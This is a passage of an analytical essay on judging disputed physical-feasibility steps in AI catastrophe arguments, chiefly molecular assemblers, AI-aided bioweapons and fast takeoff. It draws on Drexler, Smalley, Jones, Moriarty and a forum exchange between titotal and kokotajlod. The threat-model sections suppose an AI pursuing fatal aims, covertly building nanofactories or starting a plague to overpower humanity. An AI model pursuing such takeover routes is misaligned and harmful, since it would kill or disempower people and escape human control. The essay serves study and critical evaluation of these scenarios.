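# Weighing disputed claims of physical feasibility in AI catastrophe arguments

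## AI catastrophe arguments and the physical claims inside them

An AI catastrophe argument is an argument that artificial intelligence could cause a disaster for a whole society or for all of humanity. Authors differ on how severe the disaster must be. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths, and an existential risk, more narrowly, as a threat to humanity's long-term potential. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) divides the existential category into three outcomes: extinction; a collapse that leaves some people alive but from which civilization can never recover; and a permanent loss of human influence over the future, which could happen even if people remain alive and prosperous. Because people live scattered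 across the planet in very different circumstances, showing that AI could cause a terrible disaster is not enough to show that it could cause extinction.

Nick Bostrom discussed the danger of an AI catastrophe in *Superintelligence* (2014). Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, put the case more bluntly in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In some arguments an AI system itself causes the harm, and in others a person using one does. Many of these arguments require something to happen outside the computer, such as somebody or something building a device, producing a weapon, or speeding up research until nobody can keep up. Qualified people disagree sharply about whether such things can happen, how easily and how fast, so a reader weighing the whole argument has to decide how to handle that disagreement.

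### Threat models and their steps

A threat model is a step-by-step account of how a harm would come about and who or what would cause it. Each step is a claim that must be true for a given route to the harm to work.

AI companies use the term "threat model" mainly for misuse. Meta's safety framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), describes threat modelling as identifying how "threat actors could leverage frontier AI" (the most capable models of the day) to produce catastrophic outcomes. The reviewers gave Meta 39% for its risk-modelling method and wanted the company to identify the individual steps of each pathway more precisely. Researchers who worry about AI systems acting on their own use the term more broadly. Shah, in *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, splits a threat model into a development model, which explains how powerful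 AI comes to exist, and a risk model, which explains how that AI leads to catastrophe. *Clarifying AI X-risk* uses the same split to set out what its research team could agree on. Its development model is a scaled-up version of today's deep learning, with few fundamental innovations still to come. Its risk model starts from flaws in what training teaches a system to pursue.

A short threat model for a global catastrophe might run like this:

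1. Developers build AI systems that match the best human researchers.
2. Those systems improve themselves or their successors to far beyond human level within months.
3. The resulting system, or somebody who controls it, pursues an aim that most of humanity would not survive.
4. A technology that could kill or overpower most of humanity is physically possible.
5. The system can get that technology built with the laboratories, materials and helpers within its reach.
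6. Governments, companies and the public fail to notice and stop it in time.

Therefore most of humanity dies, or loses control of its future for good.

Few people who expect a catastrophe reached that view by working through such a list. When the philosopher David Chalmers asked for a standard statement of the case with premises and a conclusion, *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* replied that people's real reason is "a probabilistic update based on many lines of evidence". (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the full range of human abilities.) A numbered version is a reconstruction, but it is useful because critics can dispute a specific line.

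### Where the physical claims enter

Steps 2, 4 and 5 in the list are feasibility claims, meaning claims that something can be done. Step 4 is about what anyone could build at all, step 5 about how easily, and step 2 about how fast. Feasibility has several levels, from what the laws of nature permit to what a particular group could manage by next year, and a claim may be true at one level and false at another.

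Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, isolates the question in step 4 by leaving AI out of it. Nielsen imagines asking an all-knowing oracle whether a bright teenager with $10,000 and a spare month could follow some simple recipe to build a device that destroys the world. The answer depends on physics and existing technology. Nielsen put questions of this kind to many people and found that their intuitions varied a great deal and seemed to influence their views on AI. Expertise did not always help. The few respondents who knew the relevant physics disagreed about what a single electron of absurdly high energy would do if aimed at the Earth.

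Whether such a recipe exists is a separate question from whether an AI could find it, whether the AI's safeguards would keep it from users, and whether any user would be willing and able to carry it out. Nielsen doubts that humanity can count on a comforting answer to any of these questions, but they require different kinds of knowledge, from knowledge of nature for the first to knowledge of people for the last.

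Step 3, on aims, needs yet another kind of evidence. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) begins her outline of the standard case with the premise that any given superhuman system is likely to be "goal-directed". The reasons she lists are that goal-directed behaviour is valuable, for example economically, and that training may produce it unintentionally. On these questions, people who train AI systems and study the results have expertise that chemists lack.

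An argument for catastrophe can affect whether its claims about the human response, as in step 6, turn out to be true, but it can't affect physical facts such as which molecules are stable. Nielsen points out that a strong enough case for catastrophe would probably lead people to act in ways that prevent it.

Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, finds much the same division in Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Kraus asks how hard it is to give a superhuman AI the goals its makers intend (alignment), whether an AI with the wrong goals would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what the world will do before such an AI exists. The second question is largely, but not purely, physical. Kraus notes that tighter security at biological laboratories would make it harder for an AI to start a pandemic, so defenders can change what is practically feasible for an attacker,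 though not what is physically possible.

The book also includes a story about a fictional AI called Sable. In Kraus's retelling, one sign of how advanced Sable is is its ability to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. But a mathematical proof needs no laboratory, so an AI with that ability would still have to complete the physical steps. Sienicki and Sienicki (October 2026) warn against treating exceptional performance on a cognitive task as evidence of a complete pathway to extinction, and add that many proposed scenarios depend on capabilities nobody has yet demonstrated.

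### Three disputed claims

A **molecular assembler** is a proposed device that builds structures, in some versions including copies of itself, by positioning reactive molecules. It would rely on mechanosynthesis, in which mechanical positioning decides where a bond forms, whereas ordinary chemistry mixes ingredients and lets them collide at random. Eric Drexler first championed the idea. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (titotal, 2023) describes it as factory mass production shrunk to the scale of molecules, with tiny belts, gears and manipulators. If such a factory could build copies of itself, a single one would soon multiply into a vast number.

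A catastrophe argument has to explain how an AI that begins as software on machines people own and power could gain physical force, and the assembler is the proposed means. Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI ruin*, usually gives nanotechnology as the concrete example of how a sufficiently intelligent system would gain "overpowering capabilities independent of human infrastructure". An AI that killed everyone would lose the people who keep its computers running, so it would need an industry of its own as well as a weapon. Self-copying machinery could serve as both. Yudkowsky calls the example a lower bound, meaning that a real superintelligence could do at least this well and perhaps better by some route nobody has thought of.

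**AI-assisted biological weapons.** The claim is that AI makes biological weapons much easier to produce. The usual version assumes a person who already wants to do harm, so it doesn't depend on a premise about an AI's own goals. It depends on uplift, which is how much AI help raises a person's chance of completing a task compared with the help available otherwise. The research group AI Impacts lists the general form of the argument under the heading "catastrophic tools", with two separate premises: that AI will speed up the development of harmful technologies and that it will widen access to them.

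The biological case depends most on the second of those premises, because it lowers the number of people an attack needs. If AI can stand in for trained colleagues, one person or a small group could attempt what used to take an organisation, and there are many more small groups than capable organisations. Nielsen compares the worst version to a world in which causing mass destruction is as easy as buying a gun at Walmart, and expects surveillance and authoritarian government to follow even if things go fairly well. The premise can also appear in arguments about an AI acting for itself. In Yudkowsky and Soares's story, an AI called Sable starts a plague with no human conspirator in charge.

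A **fast takeoff** is a rise from roughly human-level to far superhuman AI within months or less. The mechanism usually proposed is a loop in which AI that has reached about human level can help improve AI, and each improvement speeds up further improvement (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, *AI Survival Stories*). Much of the dispute concerns bottlenecks, meaning inputs, such as experiments or computing power, that limit the whole process however much the other inputs grow.

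A fast takeoff removes the time to react. In the argument AI Impacts calls "loss of control via speed", people need time to make considered choices, so those choices count for less the faster events move. AI Impacts also records the reply that AI may speed up human decision-making too. People would also lose the chance to practise. Kraus describes a hopeful path on which developers use each generation of AI to make the next one safer, which requires enough time between generations to test things. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI weak enough to test safely tells you little about one strong enough to kill you. Kraus thinks this answer depends on a sudden jump in ability that they never establish. A fast takeoff lends support to the other feasibility claims as well, since a far superhuman system might get an assembler to work where human chemists have not.

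### What goes wrong around a disputed step

Some readers reject the whole argument because they find one step absurd. "Diamondoid bacteria" is Yudkowsky's name for microscopic self-copying machines built of diamond-like material. titotal reports that the critic Émile Torres cites the phrase as a reason to dismiss AI risk, calling it "patently ridiculous". *Set Sail For Fail?*, an essay that takes the risk seriously, gives "sci-fi" elements in the scenarios as a common reason why others do not.

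Other readers overlook the physical claims, often because the argument's wording makes them easy to miss. Cappelen and colleagues build their analysis on the premises that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. By "extremely powerful" they mean having the capabilities required to threaten humanity's survival. That definition is legitimate, and they discuss what those capabilities might be, but the phrase itself hides every question about devices, materials and laboratories. A reader who accepts the first premise because AI keeps getting better at tests is also accepting physical claims that the test results don't establish.

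Sienicki and Sienicki warn against both habits. They write that evidence for one step does not automatically support the entire pathway, and that blocking one step lowers the risk from that pathway but leaves open whether another exists. How much a failed step weakens an argument depends on the argument's structure. A conjunctive argument needs every step to hold, while a disjunctive argument needs only one of several routes to work. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* gives the examples of Joseph Carlsmith, who treats catastrophe from power-seeking AI as requiring six conditions together, and Soares, who treats it as something that any of several conditions could cause. The six-step list above is conjunctive as written, so its conclusion can be no more probable than its least probable step. But step 4 requires only *a* technology, so disproving assemblers would not rule out that step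 if some other technology could do the job.

People also differ in how likely they think a step is, and they seldom notice how much of the difference comes from wording. In the comments under titotal's essay, one reader gave a probability of about 80% that a general-purpose, self-copying nanofactory made of diamond-like material is possible in principle, while titotal gave 0 to 10%. When they allowed any material, the reader went up to 95% and titotal to above 95%, but titotal had in mind only something more impressive than bacteria and viruses, which may be a much more modest machine.

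Arguments about AI catastrophe also differ in where they place the burden of proof, which determines who must supply evidence and what is assumed until they do. Cappelen and colleagues place it on sceptics, arguing that they should explain how humanity will survive instead of only criticising accounts of its destruction. An article in Scientific American starts from the hypothesis that humans are too adaptable, plentiful and dispersed for AI to wipe out, and looks for evidence that would overturn it. Two readers could agree about every experiment and still reach opposite conclusions, because each expects the other side to fill the gaps in the evidence.

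Not all of those gaps will close, and some are deliberate. Nielsen observes that the most convincing case for catastrophe would describe a concrete path to it in detail, but that publishing such a description would make the catastrophe more likely. Responsible authors therefore stay vague, and critics then reject their arguments for being vague. Nielsen sympathises with an AI investor's complaint, which he quotes, that pessimists never convincingly describe how things will go wrong, but he thinks the vagueness is worth preserving. Arguments about superintelligence face a further difficulty, because any path a human author can spell out did not take superhuman intelligence to find. The vagueness of a step is therefore weak evidence against it, and does not support it.

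It is best to judge a disputed step in a fixed order. The evaluator first states exactly what is claimed to be possible, for whom and by when. The evaluator then examines the evidence, which differs in kind as well as amount for assemblers, biological weapons and fast takeoff, and asks whether the conclusion needs the step or can be reached without it. The next task is to read the experts who disagree and identify what they disagree about. The evaluator then decides which side has the burden of proof, and allows for the chance that a feasibility argument on either side contains a mistake. Combining probabilities comes last, because a number attached to a loosely worded claim can be off by as much as titotal and the reader differed.

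## Stating exactly what is claimed to be possible

Readers can check the claim that "molecular assemblers are possible" only if they know what "possible" means. In MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World*, it means that molecular manufacturing systems break no known physical law, and the article puts their products a few decades away. Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, wrote in 2001 that self-replicating mechanical nanobots are "simply not possible in our world". *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) quotes that line alongside Smalley's remark, made eleven months earlier, that a scientist who calls something impossible is probably wrong. Smalley and the article directly contradict each other only if both are talking about the laws of nature.

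Philosophers commonly treat "can" as relative to a set of facts that the speaker holds fixed. David Lewis's *The Paradoxes of Time Travel* (1976) gives the example of Lewis speaking Finnish. He can speak it in the sense that he, unlike an ape, has the larynx and nervous system for it, but in another sense he can't, because he never learned the language. Holding more facts fixed leaves fewer things possible. With technology, a speaker may hold fixed only the laws of nature, or also the materials that exist, or also the tools, people, money and time that a particular person or group has.

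### Five grades of possibility

The weakest claim is that something is *physically possible*, meaning that the laws of nature permit it. A cable running from the equator to beyond geostationary orbit is physically possible because nothing in mechanics or gravitation forbids it, while a perpetual motion machine is not.

A stronger claim is that a *workable design* exists, meaning some arrangement of real materials that would do the job if it were already built. "Exists" has its mathematical sense, so nobody needs to have drawn the design yet. This claim is harder to defend for the cable, because no material that manufacturers now produce in bulk could carry its own weight over that distance.

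Something that would work once finished may still be impossible to build from what exists now. A stone arch stands when it is complete, but it collapses during construction if the mason lays the stones one by one without a supporting frame. The claim that a civilisation with unlimited time could *eventually build* something means that some sequence of steps leads to it, including the steps needed to make any temporary supports.

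*Practically feasible* means that a given agent can build the thing with given resources in a given time. Drexler's favourite illustration is spaceflight. Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009) recounts that early twentieth-century engineers understood the physics of rockets and could estimate the strength and weight of large aluminium structures. Those who studied the matter were confident that multistage chemical rockets could reach orbit, but they lacked the metalworking and engineering skill to make one. In 1920 orbital flight had a workable design, at least in outline, but no government could achieve it until the Soviet Union did in 1957.

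The most demanding claim is that the agent could do all this *unnoticed*. The charity evaluator GiveWell interviewed several specialists for its 2015 overview, *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*. They thought a sudden jump in dangerous capability was extremely unlikely to surprise a close observer of the field unless the work went on inside a secret "Manhattan Project", and they disagreed about how plausible such a project was. The real Manhattan Project stayed hidden from the American public but not from Soviet spies, so anyone who claims secrecy also has to specify who would fail to notice.

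### Why evidence does not carry upwards

Whatever an agent can build unnoticed, it can build, and whatever it can build breaks no physical law. For one and the same machine, a person's credences should therefore keep this order:

P(unnoticed) ≤ P(practically feasible) ≤ P(eventually buildable) ≤ P(workable design) ≤ P(physically possible)

Proving that physics forbids the machine would reduce to zero the probabilities that someone builds it and that it causes a catastrophe, but proving that physics permits it would not necessarily raise either one.

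Drexler meant his method for the right-hand side of that line. Appendix A of his technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) presents "theoretical applied science", also called exploratory engineering, as a way to study devices that nobody can yet build. Phoenix, an advocate of the approach, quotes its rules in *Science vs. engineering vs. theoretical applied nanotechnology*. The analyst first rejects anything that would violate the second law of thermodynamics. A stricter rule then excludes proposals without adequate support, such as a device that needs materials stronger than accepted physical models describe. That rule would exclude the orbital cable until somebody named a material for it. The remaining proposals give a lower bound on how well physically possible devices can perform.

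Yudkowsky's lower bound on what a superintelligence could accomplish does not follow from this one, because a calculation of how fast a finished factory would run does not show how long anyone would take to build it.

The confidence that *Nanosystems* provides about a design comes partly from ignoring whether anybody could make it. In *The physical basis of high-throughput atomically precise manufacturing*, Drexler (2013) says that present technology forces a choice between studying devices that suit the laboratory and devices that suit reliable computer modelling. He chose the second. Stiff structures with strong bonds in every direction are easy to model, because small errors in the assumed forces hardly change the result, but he grants that they will be among the hardest things to synthesise. In *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler* (2015), notes of an interview with the grant-making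 organisation Open Philanthropy, he describes the same trade-off as a gradient. Soft, water-based nanotechnology is difficult to design but relatively simple to fabricate, while the hard kind is simple to design but not yet possible to fabricate.

According to GiveWell, a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences identified no specific technical flaw in Drexler's calculations, but held that nobody could reliably predict the speeds, error rates or range of reactions that such systems would eventually attain.

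*Nanosystems* claims more than physical possibility. Rintamaki (2024), in *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, quotes its opening, where Drexler says that his devices appear "both physically possible and practically realizable". Drexler says that one system would assemble a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds (just under three hours), and that a production system could double its own capital stock in the same time. These are good claims because a working device could show them to be true or false. "Practically realizable" is a weaker claim without a builder, budget or date.

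*Drexler's Nanotech Forecast* summarises Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation* as predicting molecular assemblers within 30 years, a deadline that passed in 2016. This refutes a forecast about what people *would* do. Whether they *could* have built assemblers with enough money is harder to say, and the essay goes back and forth on whether military funding would have been enough. By 2015 Drexler was distinguishing between the two claims. He told Open Philanthropy that he did not expect nanofactories in the next ten years, though a well-organised and properly focused effort might possibly achieve them in that time.

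### One failed design and a whole class

A particular design is feasible only if all its parts work, while a class of designs is feasible if at least one design in it works. People who argue about assemblers often switch between claims about a particular design and claims about the whole class.

Freitas and Merkle concede that some aspect of any preliminary design will almost certainly prove unworkable, but deny that this makes designing worthless. They advise choosing solutions that have many close alternatives, so that if a part fails, a similar one can replace it. They call the size of this "design space" the most important reason to believe that feasible designs exist. The forum essay *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* goes further. Its author, who admits to knowing little physics, would concede only if physicists broadly agreed that Drexler's designs and everything sufficiently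 similar were impossible. The author thinks that, in practice, this would mean showing that existing biology is close to optimal.

Asking critics to refute every possible design separately asks too much, because they can refute a whole class by finding a fault that its members share. A large number of possible designs is not evidence that any of them works. Inventors have drawn many perpetual motion machines, and a single physical law rules them all out. The physicist Philip Moriarty made a similar argument about molecular nanotechnology in the comments under Soft Machines' *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*. He had spent some time on the surface physics of one proposed diamond-building reaction, and he asked an advocate whether similar problems wouldn't turn up in every system proposed for mechanosynthesis. Changing the tool tip may fix a problem caused by that particular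 tip, but it may only move a problem caused by putting highly reactive surfaces close together. Critics who refute a design should therefore state how far the fault extends to other designs, which most of them don't do.

### Existence proofs and how far they reach

The quickest way to show that something is possible is to point to an existing example. Living cells are full of molecular machines and copy themselves, so self-replicating molecular machinery is possible. No serious party to the dispute denies this. Richard Jones, a physicist and critic of Drexler who writes Soft Machines, takes cell biology as proof that functional machines on the scale of single molecules are possible in principle. Drexler points to the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins by positioning activated building blocks in an order set by genetic instructions. He claims that ribosomes demonstrate, in a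 very different context, each basic operation his factories need.

How much the proof is worth depends on how different the context is. A cell works in warm water with soft parts, and its molecules reach their places largely through random jostling (Brownian motion). Drexler's mature factory would be dry and have stiff parts, and machinery would carry each molecule to its place. Jones considers these quite different design principles. He thinks proponents seriously underestimate the problems that surface forces and Brownian motion would cause for scaled-down mechanical engineering, particularly outside a very cold, very high vacuum.

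Muireall, commenting on *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, observed that much of the supposed advantage of diamond-like machinery comes from being stiff enough to do the same thing every time with atomic precision. Without that stiffness, transport depends on diffusion, each step succeeds only with some probability, and the designer needs systems for repair and recycling. Such a machine is possible, since cells work this way, but it lacks much of what made the assembler worth proposing.

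In the forum debate under *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right*, one commenter offered small animals as a larger existence proof. The commenter argued that they already show a self-contained industrial base doubling in one to three days, and that engineers could in principle turn such growth into large biological robots under an AI's control. Another replied that this goes far beyond the proof of concept, because either millions of fly-sized bodies would have to merge without producing too much waste heat, or flies would need a sophistication that no fly has shown.

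The term "self-replicating" needs the same scrutiny, because everything that copies itself uses inputs. A third commenter noted that a machine shop can make most of another machine shop's components, but can't realistically make its own electronics or high-speed steel. The commenter guessed that reproducing the rest would take around five years. Someone who calls a machine self-replicating should say whether it starts from raw rock and air, refined feedstock, or the world economy.

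Existence proofs play different roles in the other two disputes. Past pandemics prove that disease can kill tens of millions of people, but they don't establish whether an untrained person with an AI model could cause a pandemic. The human brain proves that matter can have human-level intelligence, but it doesn't prove a fast takeoff.

### A worked example: the exchange under titotal's post

titotal had guessed that atomically precise manufacturing would take at least 60 years at the current rate of research, if it happens at all. In September 2023, kokotajlod, a reader who disagreed with titotal about nanofactories, opened their exchange by conceding that human scientists working alone would probably not get there in our lifetimes. kokotajlod was interested in whether a million superintelligences could do it in a few years or less.

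| Claim | kokotajlod | titotal |
|---|---|---|
| A self-copying, general-purpose nanofactory made of diamondoid is possible in principle | about 80% | 0 to 10% |
| Something of the kind is possible in some material | 95%, for a machine dramatically more impressive and programmable than ordinary life | above 95%, for a replicator more impressive than bacteria and viruses |
| If it is possible at all, a galactic empire of superintelligences could build it in a million years | "of course" | almost certain |
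| A million superintelligences could build it within a few years | about 50% | guesses no |
| The machine that appears consists of diamondoid | about 5% | expects another material |

The widest gap is in the top row, and at least some of it exists because the two writers addressed different questions. kokotajlod asked whether any configuration of atoms would do. titotal assessed a process in which diamondoid machines, working massively in parallel, build diamondoid and everything else, and reasoned that one unworkable step would make the process fail. They may also have meant different materials. titotal explains that chemists mostly use "diamondoid" for a family of cage-shaped hydrocarbons, while advocates of molecular nanotechnology extend it to any very strong, stiff solid, including sapphire.

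The gap also makes little difference to what either of them expects to happen. kokotajlod thinks a diamondoid factory is probably possible but gives only about a 5% chance that diamondoid is what gets built, because some other material that is good enough would probably take far less work.

Yudkowsky said in the thread that he now mostly talks about "covalently bonded" bacteria instead. titotal objected that covalent bonds hold every existing bacterium together, so the new phrase doesn't exclude any of them. titotal preferred kokotajlod's "some sort of super-powerful nanofactory-like thing", which is vague but isn't presented as chemistry.

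titotal's high figure in the second row is compatible with serious doubt about a programmable factory, because titotal admitted to having no idea how impressive the limits of possibility are. On the galactic empire the two really do agree. That settles the question of eventual building, given that the thing is possible at all, and leaves practical feasibility.

Most of the remaining argument was about time and experiments. titotal thought laboratory work would be the bottleneck, because an AI that relies on human technicians works at a human pace, and an AI that wants to do without them first needs an automated laboratory, which would take humans, and probably more than a few years, to build. kokotajlod answered that the humans would do only the manual work and needn't set the pace, and that the automated laboratory might take less than a year to build, or a couple of years at most.

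kokotajlod proposed spreading one's credence over many powers of ten of extra research effort, beyond all that humans have done so far. As an illustration, the first tenfold increase might get a 5% chance of being enough, the second 5% of what remained, and so on. After *k* tenfold increases the chance of success is then 1 − 0.95^*k*, which passes 50% only at the fourteenth. The sum shows where the disagreement sits. Everything depends on how many powers of ten a million superintelligences could add in a few years, and neither of them worked that out. titotal thought the galaxy a misleading place to start, because it comes with planets full of laboratories, and on Earth somebody has to build the laboratories first.

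Secrecy was the other difference, and it took several replies to surface. titotal had pictured an AI building nanotechnology covertly, as a means of defeating humanity. kokotajlod had assumed no such thing and was imagining superintelligences with "an obedient human nation of servants". titotal doubted that nobody in such a nation would tip anyone off. kokotajlod agreed that covert work would probably be significantly harder. So the thread contains two claims that deserve separate numbers:

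- A million cooperating superintelligences, with the open help of an obedient country, could build a programmable, self-copying nanofactory of some material within, say, three years.
- The same systems could do it before anyone able to stop them found out.

kokotajlod's 50% belongs to something like the first. kokotajlod also gave about 50% to the forecast that we will see such a machine, which is a different claim again, since it depends on whether the superintelligences come to exist and choose to build one. Both writers described their figures as guesses. titotal doubted the first claim and disputed that a million cooperating superintelligences were likely in the first place, and no chemistry experiment will resolve that part.

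### Two proposals under one name

People use "assembler" and "nanotechnology" for two of Drexler's proposals, which make different claims. In *Engines of Creation*, he described very small, mobile assemblers that would bond atoms into stable patterns and could build, in words that GiveWell quotes, "almost anything that the laws of nature allow to exist". His later proposal, atomically precise manufacturing (APM), replaces the mobile assemblers with a factory that could fit on a desk or be larger. The factory would take in simple molecules, and arrays of tiny devices inside it would guide reactive molecules together to make objects specified by a data file.

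Drexler told Open Philanthropy that the two books also met different standards of proof. *Engines of Creation* tried to estimate the boundary of the possible, counting everything that could be made by machines that could themselves be made by machines we can make today. *Nanosystems* argued more conservatively for a smaller range of input materials and applications. He complained that critics, including Smalley, had attacked an impossibly universal device he never proposed. He has some support in the 1986 book, which warns that assemblers will not be able to build everything that could exist, although *Nanomedicine, Volume I* traces the phrase "universal assembler" to one of its section headings. Hasty critics also had some excuse, because "almost anything" and "not everything" are close in meaning.

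Confusing the two ideas can make a claim look either weaker or better supported than it is. A Royal Society report dismissed molecular manufacturing, but GiveWell judged that the relevant pages seemed to concern the older idea, so it is unclear whether the criticism applies to APM. Drexler considers the case for APM the stronger of the two, but a reader can accept it without accepting that small machines could copy themselves out in the open. Drexler says such machines would need deliberate design, and GiveWell was highly uncertain whether anyone could make them. Yudkowsky's "diamondoid bacteria" are machines of this kind, much closer to the 1986 assembler than to a desktop factory.

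Even "APM" is too vague a term to assign a probability to. The people GiveWell interviewed generally found it plausible that some form of APM was feasible in principle, but GiveWell could not fully establish which features they had in mind: the range of materials, the size of the products, the speed, or the ability of one factory to make another.

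## Molecular assemblers: the debate and the evidence

Drexler first published the idea behind the assembler in 1981, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. He says the core of the proposal, mechanically positioning reactive molecules, has not changed since. He presented the idea to the general public in *Engines of Creation* (1986), where he promised pollution-free production and something close to immortality, but also warned that replicating assemblers threatened life on Earth. *Nanosystems* (1992), which grew out of his doctoral thesis at MIT, supplied the calculations.

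Smalley, who won the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, cage-shaped molecules of carbon, told Drexler that reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991 had started his own journey in nanotechnology. But he believed that talk of dangerous nanobots threatened public support for research. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis* summarises the two objections to molecular assemblers that he published in Scientific American in September 2001. The "fat fingers" objection is that a reaction involves many atoms at once, so a machine that had to control all of them would need more fingers than the space could hold. The "sticky fingers" objection is that a fragment bonds to the tool carrying it, so the tool can't reliably release it in the right place. If either objection holds, such a machine is physically impossible, however much money and time go into building it.

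### The four letters of 2003

*Chemical & Engineering News* published the debate between Drexler and Smalley on 1 December 2003. Baum (2003), in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, introduced their letters by asking whether devices that position molecules for precise reactions "in almost any environment" are physically possible. By then, Drexler was defending a more limited proposal, a factory with a controlled interior.

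In his opening letter, Drexler denied that assemblers would have fingers. He wrote that an assembler would position whole reactive molecules, carrying out precise chemistry without gripping individual atoms, as enzymes and ribosomes do. On this view, Smalley had refuted a machine that nobody had proposed. Smalley conceded most of this narrow point in his reply, saying they now agreed that an assembler with computer-controlled fingers for single atoms would never work. He added that larger building blocks would make the problem worse, since each contains more atoms to control.

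Turning to the comparison with enzymes, Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but asked where the machine would get its enzymes and how it would detect damaged ones. His main objection was that enzymes and ribosomes work in water, so they can't build anything that is chemically unstable in water, which is why living things make no steel, aluminium or crystals of silicon. An assembler that depends on water would have the same limits. One that works without water would need a kind of chemistry that, he wrote, "has eluded us for centuries", and he asked Drexler to describe it. The debate had moved from whether a mechanical hand could grip an atom to whether any chemistry outside water is both precise and varied enough to build machinery.

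Smalley had treated enzymes as part of the design, but Drexler had mentioned them as an analogy. In the third letter Drexler said that his factories would contain no enzymes, no living cells and no swarms of roaming nanobots. Conveyors and positioning devices would bring the reactants together, a process he called machine-phase chemistry. In a liquid, molecules collide at every angle, so a chemist can target a particular site only if it is more reactive than the rest. A machine that controls which sites meet can make just one of two identical sites react. It also prevents most side reactions by keeping the wrong molecules apart. The individual atoms stay bonded to their neighbours during the reaction, so nothing else needs to hold them.

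From this Drexler predicted that suitably chosen reactants would allow each device to perform a million or more steps per second, with errors as rare as those of a computer's switches. If some conditions gave the wrong product, he argued, the designer would choose other conditions or another product. He presented the remaining issues, including transport, component failure and error rates, as systems engineering. His answer was reasoned but theoretical. Smalley had asked him to describe an actual chemistry, and Drexler referred him to *Nanosystems* and to computer studies by Ralph Merkle and others.

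Smalley made his best argument in his last letter. He granted that a robot arm pushing two molecules together will produce a reaction, but "most of the time it won't be the reaction you want". When molecules react, many atoms shift at once. A cluster of 20 atoms has 60 coordinates (three for each atom), while a rigid arm controls at most six, three for position and three for orientation. Smalley thought that guiding the rest required a large group of surrounding atoms arranged in just the right way, something very like an enzyme, with a liquid around it. Drexler's answer, implicit in his third letter, is that the remaining coordinates don't need to be steered if the forces between the atoms carry them to the right product, and that a good designer picks reactions in which this happens.

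Smalley had never seen a convincing argument that the list of conditions and products for which such reactions work reliably could be "anything but a very, very short list". By this point the dispute had moved from a claim of absolute impossibility to the question of how many reactions would work. Only experiments could answer that, and neither man had any to offer. Moriarty, who later ran some, said in IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly* that Smalley had misunderstood key aspects of the proposal but had raised other important criticisms. Nobody GiveWell interviewed in 2015 suggested that the letters had settled the matter.

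### Thermal motion and missing chemistry

Richard Jones's objection starts from heat. Every part of a machine jiggles, and the softer its support, the further it moves. For a part held by a support of stiffness *k*, the typical displacement is

σ = √(*k*<sub>B</sub>*T* / *k*)

where *T* is the absolute temperature and *k*<sub>B</sub> is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature a support with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre lets the part stray by about 0.02 nanometres, which is small beside the 0.15 nanometres between two bonded carbon atoms. With a support a hundred times softer the figure is 0.2 nanometres, and the part can no longer tell one atom from the next. *Nanosystems* calls for positioning to about 0.1 nanometres. Drexler's preference for diamond-like materials follows from this, and so does Jones's preference for copying biology, which uses soft parts and makes the jiggling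 do useful work.

Jones took the biological side in a public debate at the University of Nottingham in August 2005. In the transcript, *NanoDebate*, one speaker explains that friction and random thermal motion dominate at the scale of biological machines and inertia has almost no effect, so a simulation that shows such a machine moving like clockwork is misleading. This is a strong argument about machines in liquid. A dry factory would avoid the liquid's drag, but its parts would still vibrate and their surfaces would still attract each other. Drexler's 2003 reply, that biological machines build more machines despite thermal motion, repeats the existence proof from living cells and doesn't show that stiff machinery can do the same.

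GiveWell reports that Jones also doubted that anyone could develop hard machines from soft ones, which is the route Drexler proposes. Drexler would start with soft machines made of biological materials. The first, a kind of molecular 3D printer working in solution, would be accurate to about one nanometre, and its parts would be too floppy to position small molecules. Mechanosynthesis needs ten times that precision. In terms of the grades of possibility, Jones was questioning whether anyone could eventually build a design that might work if it already existed.

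Moriarty's criticism is more practical, and more favourable to Drexler than it first appears. Writing in *Nanotechnology*, Moriarty (2005) called computer-controlled chemistry with single molecules "inspiring yet demonstrably valid". But he found that *Nanosystems* lacked the equivalent of a computer's machine language, meaning the detailed reactions, specific to each material, that would carry out the assembly instructions. At the time, nobody had performed even the simplest reaction in the book, the mechanical removal of one hydrogen atom, and no experimental programme existed to develop such reactions. Moriarty thought such a programme would be a laudable goal, but he expected it to succeed only for a narrow, well-chosen set of materials. He considered the claim that assemblers could make "virtually anything" fundamentally flawed.

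Moriarty's objection, like Smalley's, is that assemblers could make only a short list of materials, but it doesn't depend on enzymes or water. He told IEEE Spectrum that Drexler had made a "careful and clever choice" of system in *Nanosystems*, and that he had never understood why advocates extended the scheme to practically every element. An advocate can accept this criticism and still defend much of the case for assemblers. Drexler himself discusses a limited range of materials, so GiveWell was unsure how much he and Moriarty disagreed, if at all. A factory that could make only a few materials might still be able to copy itself if it were made of those materials.

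### Two official reviews

Drexler called for an independent scientific review in both of his letters. Within three years, two committees, one on each side of the Atlantic, briefly examined the question.

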